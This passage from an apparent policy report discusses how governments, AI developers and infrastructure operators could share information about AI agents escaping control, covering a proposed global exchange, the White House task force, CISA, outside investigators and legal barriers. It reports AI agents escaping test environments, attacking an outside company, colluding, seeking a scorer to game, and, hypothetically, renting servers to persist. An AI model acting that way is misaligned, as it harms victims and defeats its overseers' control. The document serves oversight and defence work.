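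Mittelsteadt and colleagues want a global body with a wider reach, called the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. It would collect signals from the companies that agents depend on, including model developers and cloud platforms. It would also coordinate action against hostile agents, whereas an ordinary ISAC mainly passes on warnings. They argue that agents could attack many sectors and countries at once, and that defences organised by sector and nation may not be enough. This is also a reason not to rely on an American centre for American infrastructure. In the 2029 story, Western and Chinese companies each held part of the evidence, so a national centre would have received only one part.

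A global exchange would be much harder to set up, though. Governments that spy on each other's cloud providers won't readily pool their logs, and a body that can coordinate shutdowns needs rules about whose requests it will honour. A national centre could start sooner and exchange a small set of warnings with its foreign counterparts. To help with escaped agents, either body would also need to accept reports from members that their own systems may be the attackers, which security exchanges weren't built to handle.

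On 15 July, the US government announced a narrower group for sharing information. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that AI developers and providers of essential services would use it to share information about software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agents had finished attacking Hugging Face two days earlier, but neither company yet knew whose agents they were, and they could not have learned this from a list of vulnerabilities.

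AI companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the largest developers belong to. Slides from NIST's workshop describe what passes through it:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to frontier models or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, such as advanced hacking skills

The Forum has no part in mandatory reporting, which probably makes members more willing to talk. Its categories cover what people do to models and what models can do, but they have no obvious place for findings about what a model *tends* to do. OpenAI's agents' interest in a scorer that didn't exist might count as a weakness if members interpret that category broadly. Adding a fourth category for unexpected behaviour would be a small change that would let a developer warn others that a certain kind of test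 had led its agents to look for a way out.

### The White House task force and CISA

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society. Similar coordination was needed in July, when an AI company and its victim were investigating the same attack separately.

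The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the report will assess risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". An escaped agent that breaks into a power company belongs in both the first and third areas. If different advisers write those chapters without talking to each other, they could easily produce incompatible accounts of it.

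CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' concern that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. The concern seems justified, because CISA already helps those operators with incidents and knows what a water utility can do at short notice. The agency may be contributing in private, and it did help write the October guidance. But operators need to be told publicly, and in advance, which office to call if they suspect an AI agent.

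A separate proposal would give CISA a larger role. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report recommending that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. AI companies would then get access to more federal services and tools. The designation is meant to protect models and data centres from attack, so by itself it would treat AI companies as potential victims. It would help with escaped agents mainly by giving those companies a regular working relationship with CISA before an incident.

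### Letting outsiders investigate

METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI is the best example so far of safety researchers doing what a forensic team does after a break-in. The researchers read transcripts to look for a motive, which an ordinary forensic team might not have thought to do. No one could have determined the motive from Hugging Face's logs.

Outsiders are also useful because companies are slow to find or disclose these events. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that AI companies often disclosed the year's breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

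This arrangement is weak because the company decides whether to invite anyone. An air accident investigator can insist on seeing the wreckage, whereas METR depended on OpenAI for access, time and computing credit. The October guidance improves on this a little, since NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to find independent auditors and evaluators as part of their preparations. An agreement signed in advance could settle how long the investigators may stay, which records they may copy and whether the company can edit their findings. It should also pair a forensic specialist, who would know which logs an agent could have altered, with an alignment researcher, who would know how far to trust a model's written reasoning.

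### What stands in the way

AI companies want to keep unreleased models secret from rivals, and governments want to keep their hacking tools secret from everyone. A full transcript of an agent's activity may reveal both, along with working attacks. Security organisations already use the Traffic Light Protocol, which partly solves this problem by labelling information to show how far recipients may share it. The October guidance is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it, while TLP:RED limits a document to named recipients. An operator could publish the addresses its escaped agent used, give the victim a list of what the agent took, and show the transcript only to investigators. But labels can't make an intelligence agency admit that an agent is its own. The most realistic remedy for that is an official outside the programme who has the clearance to know about it and the duty to warn victims.

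In workshop slides, McGregor writes that safety data is also evidence in product liability cases, which makes it politically difficult to collect. The task force discussed part of this problem on 12 November when, according to Constantin, its members considered how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, and Emil Michael described progress on national reporting standards for AI developers.

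The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main existing protection for companies that share threat data, is about to expire. It shields them from some lawsuits when they share this data with each other or the government. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026 and that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the law is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

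Renewing the Act is the obvious first step, but it wouldn't be enough for loss of control. The Act protects technical information about threats, such as the addresses an intruder used, but probably not a developer's admission that a training exercise rewarded its model for cheating, which may be what other developers most need to hear. Congress could add a narrow protection for near-misses. McGregor points out that governments use a great deal of AI themselves, so they have their own reasons to collect records of accidents. Their contracts could require suppliers to provide these records, without any new law on liability.

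Well-meant rules could also discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum material from NIST's workshop warns against schemes in which telling a peer about a problem accidentally triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. A developer facing that duty would ask its lawyers before warning anyone. A short grace period would help, because the developer could warn other companies early and check the facts before the regulator's reporting period began.

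**Antitrust.** Competitors who meet to discuss their products risk breaking competition law. The 2015 Act exempts companies that exchange threat information for security purposes, but this exemption would lapse with the Act's other protections unless Congress renews the Act. Even with the exemption, a warning that agents have found a way out of a common test environment is much easier to defend than an agreement to delay a release. Companies can lower the risk by sending warnings through a neutral body and leaving out prices and launch dates. A written opinion from the competition authorities on what such a body may handle would probably reassure lawyers more than general encouragement to cooperate.

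Security analysts mostly want evidence from real incidents, as MITRE does before it adds a technique to ATT&CK. Safety researchers often rely on experiments to find dangerous tendencies before they hurt anyone. Each group has reason to criticize the other's evidence, since a contrived experiment may exaggerate a danger and a catalogue of past attacks leaves out those that haven't happened yet.

The fields don't have to settle on one standard if they label the evidence for each claim. A shared threat model could mark every stage as seen in a real incident, reproduced in a test, or inferred. In the 2029 story, escape from a test environment and movement through a network would be marked as seen in a real incident, because both happened in July. Agents that pay for their own servers and survive for months would be marked as inferred. AISI's replays are a good way to connect these categories,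 because the researchers began with a real incident and changed one condition at a time.

Many security professionals have sat through sales presentations about unstoppable AI hackers, so a story about self-sustaining rogue agents can sound like another sales pitch. Safety researchers can point out that agents colluding to attack an outside company would have sounded like fiction in April. Repeating either argument is unlikely to persuade the other side. It would help if people who take the scenario seriously and people who doubt it each said which observation would change their view. Whether an agent rents a server without being told to and keeps itself running there for a week would be a fair test for both.

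Joint exercises may be the best remedy, because they don't require agreement about what is likely. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend drills for control incidents. An AI company, a cloud provider, a utility and CISA could spend an afternoon working through the first four rows of the table, starting from a strange log entry found after hours. They might discover, for example, that the AI company has no phone number for the cloud provider's night shift. Participants who think the last three rows are science fiction could still take part.
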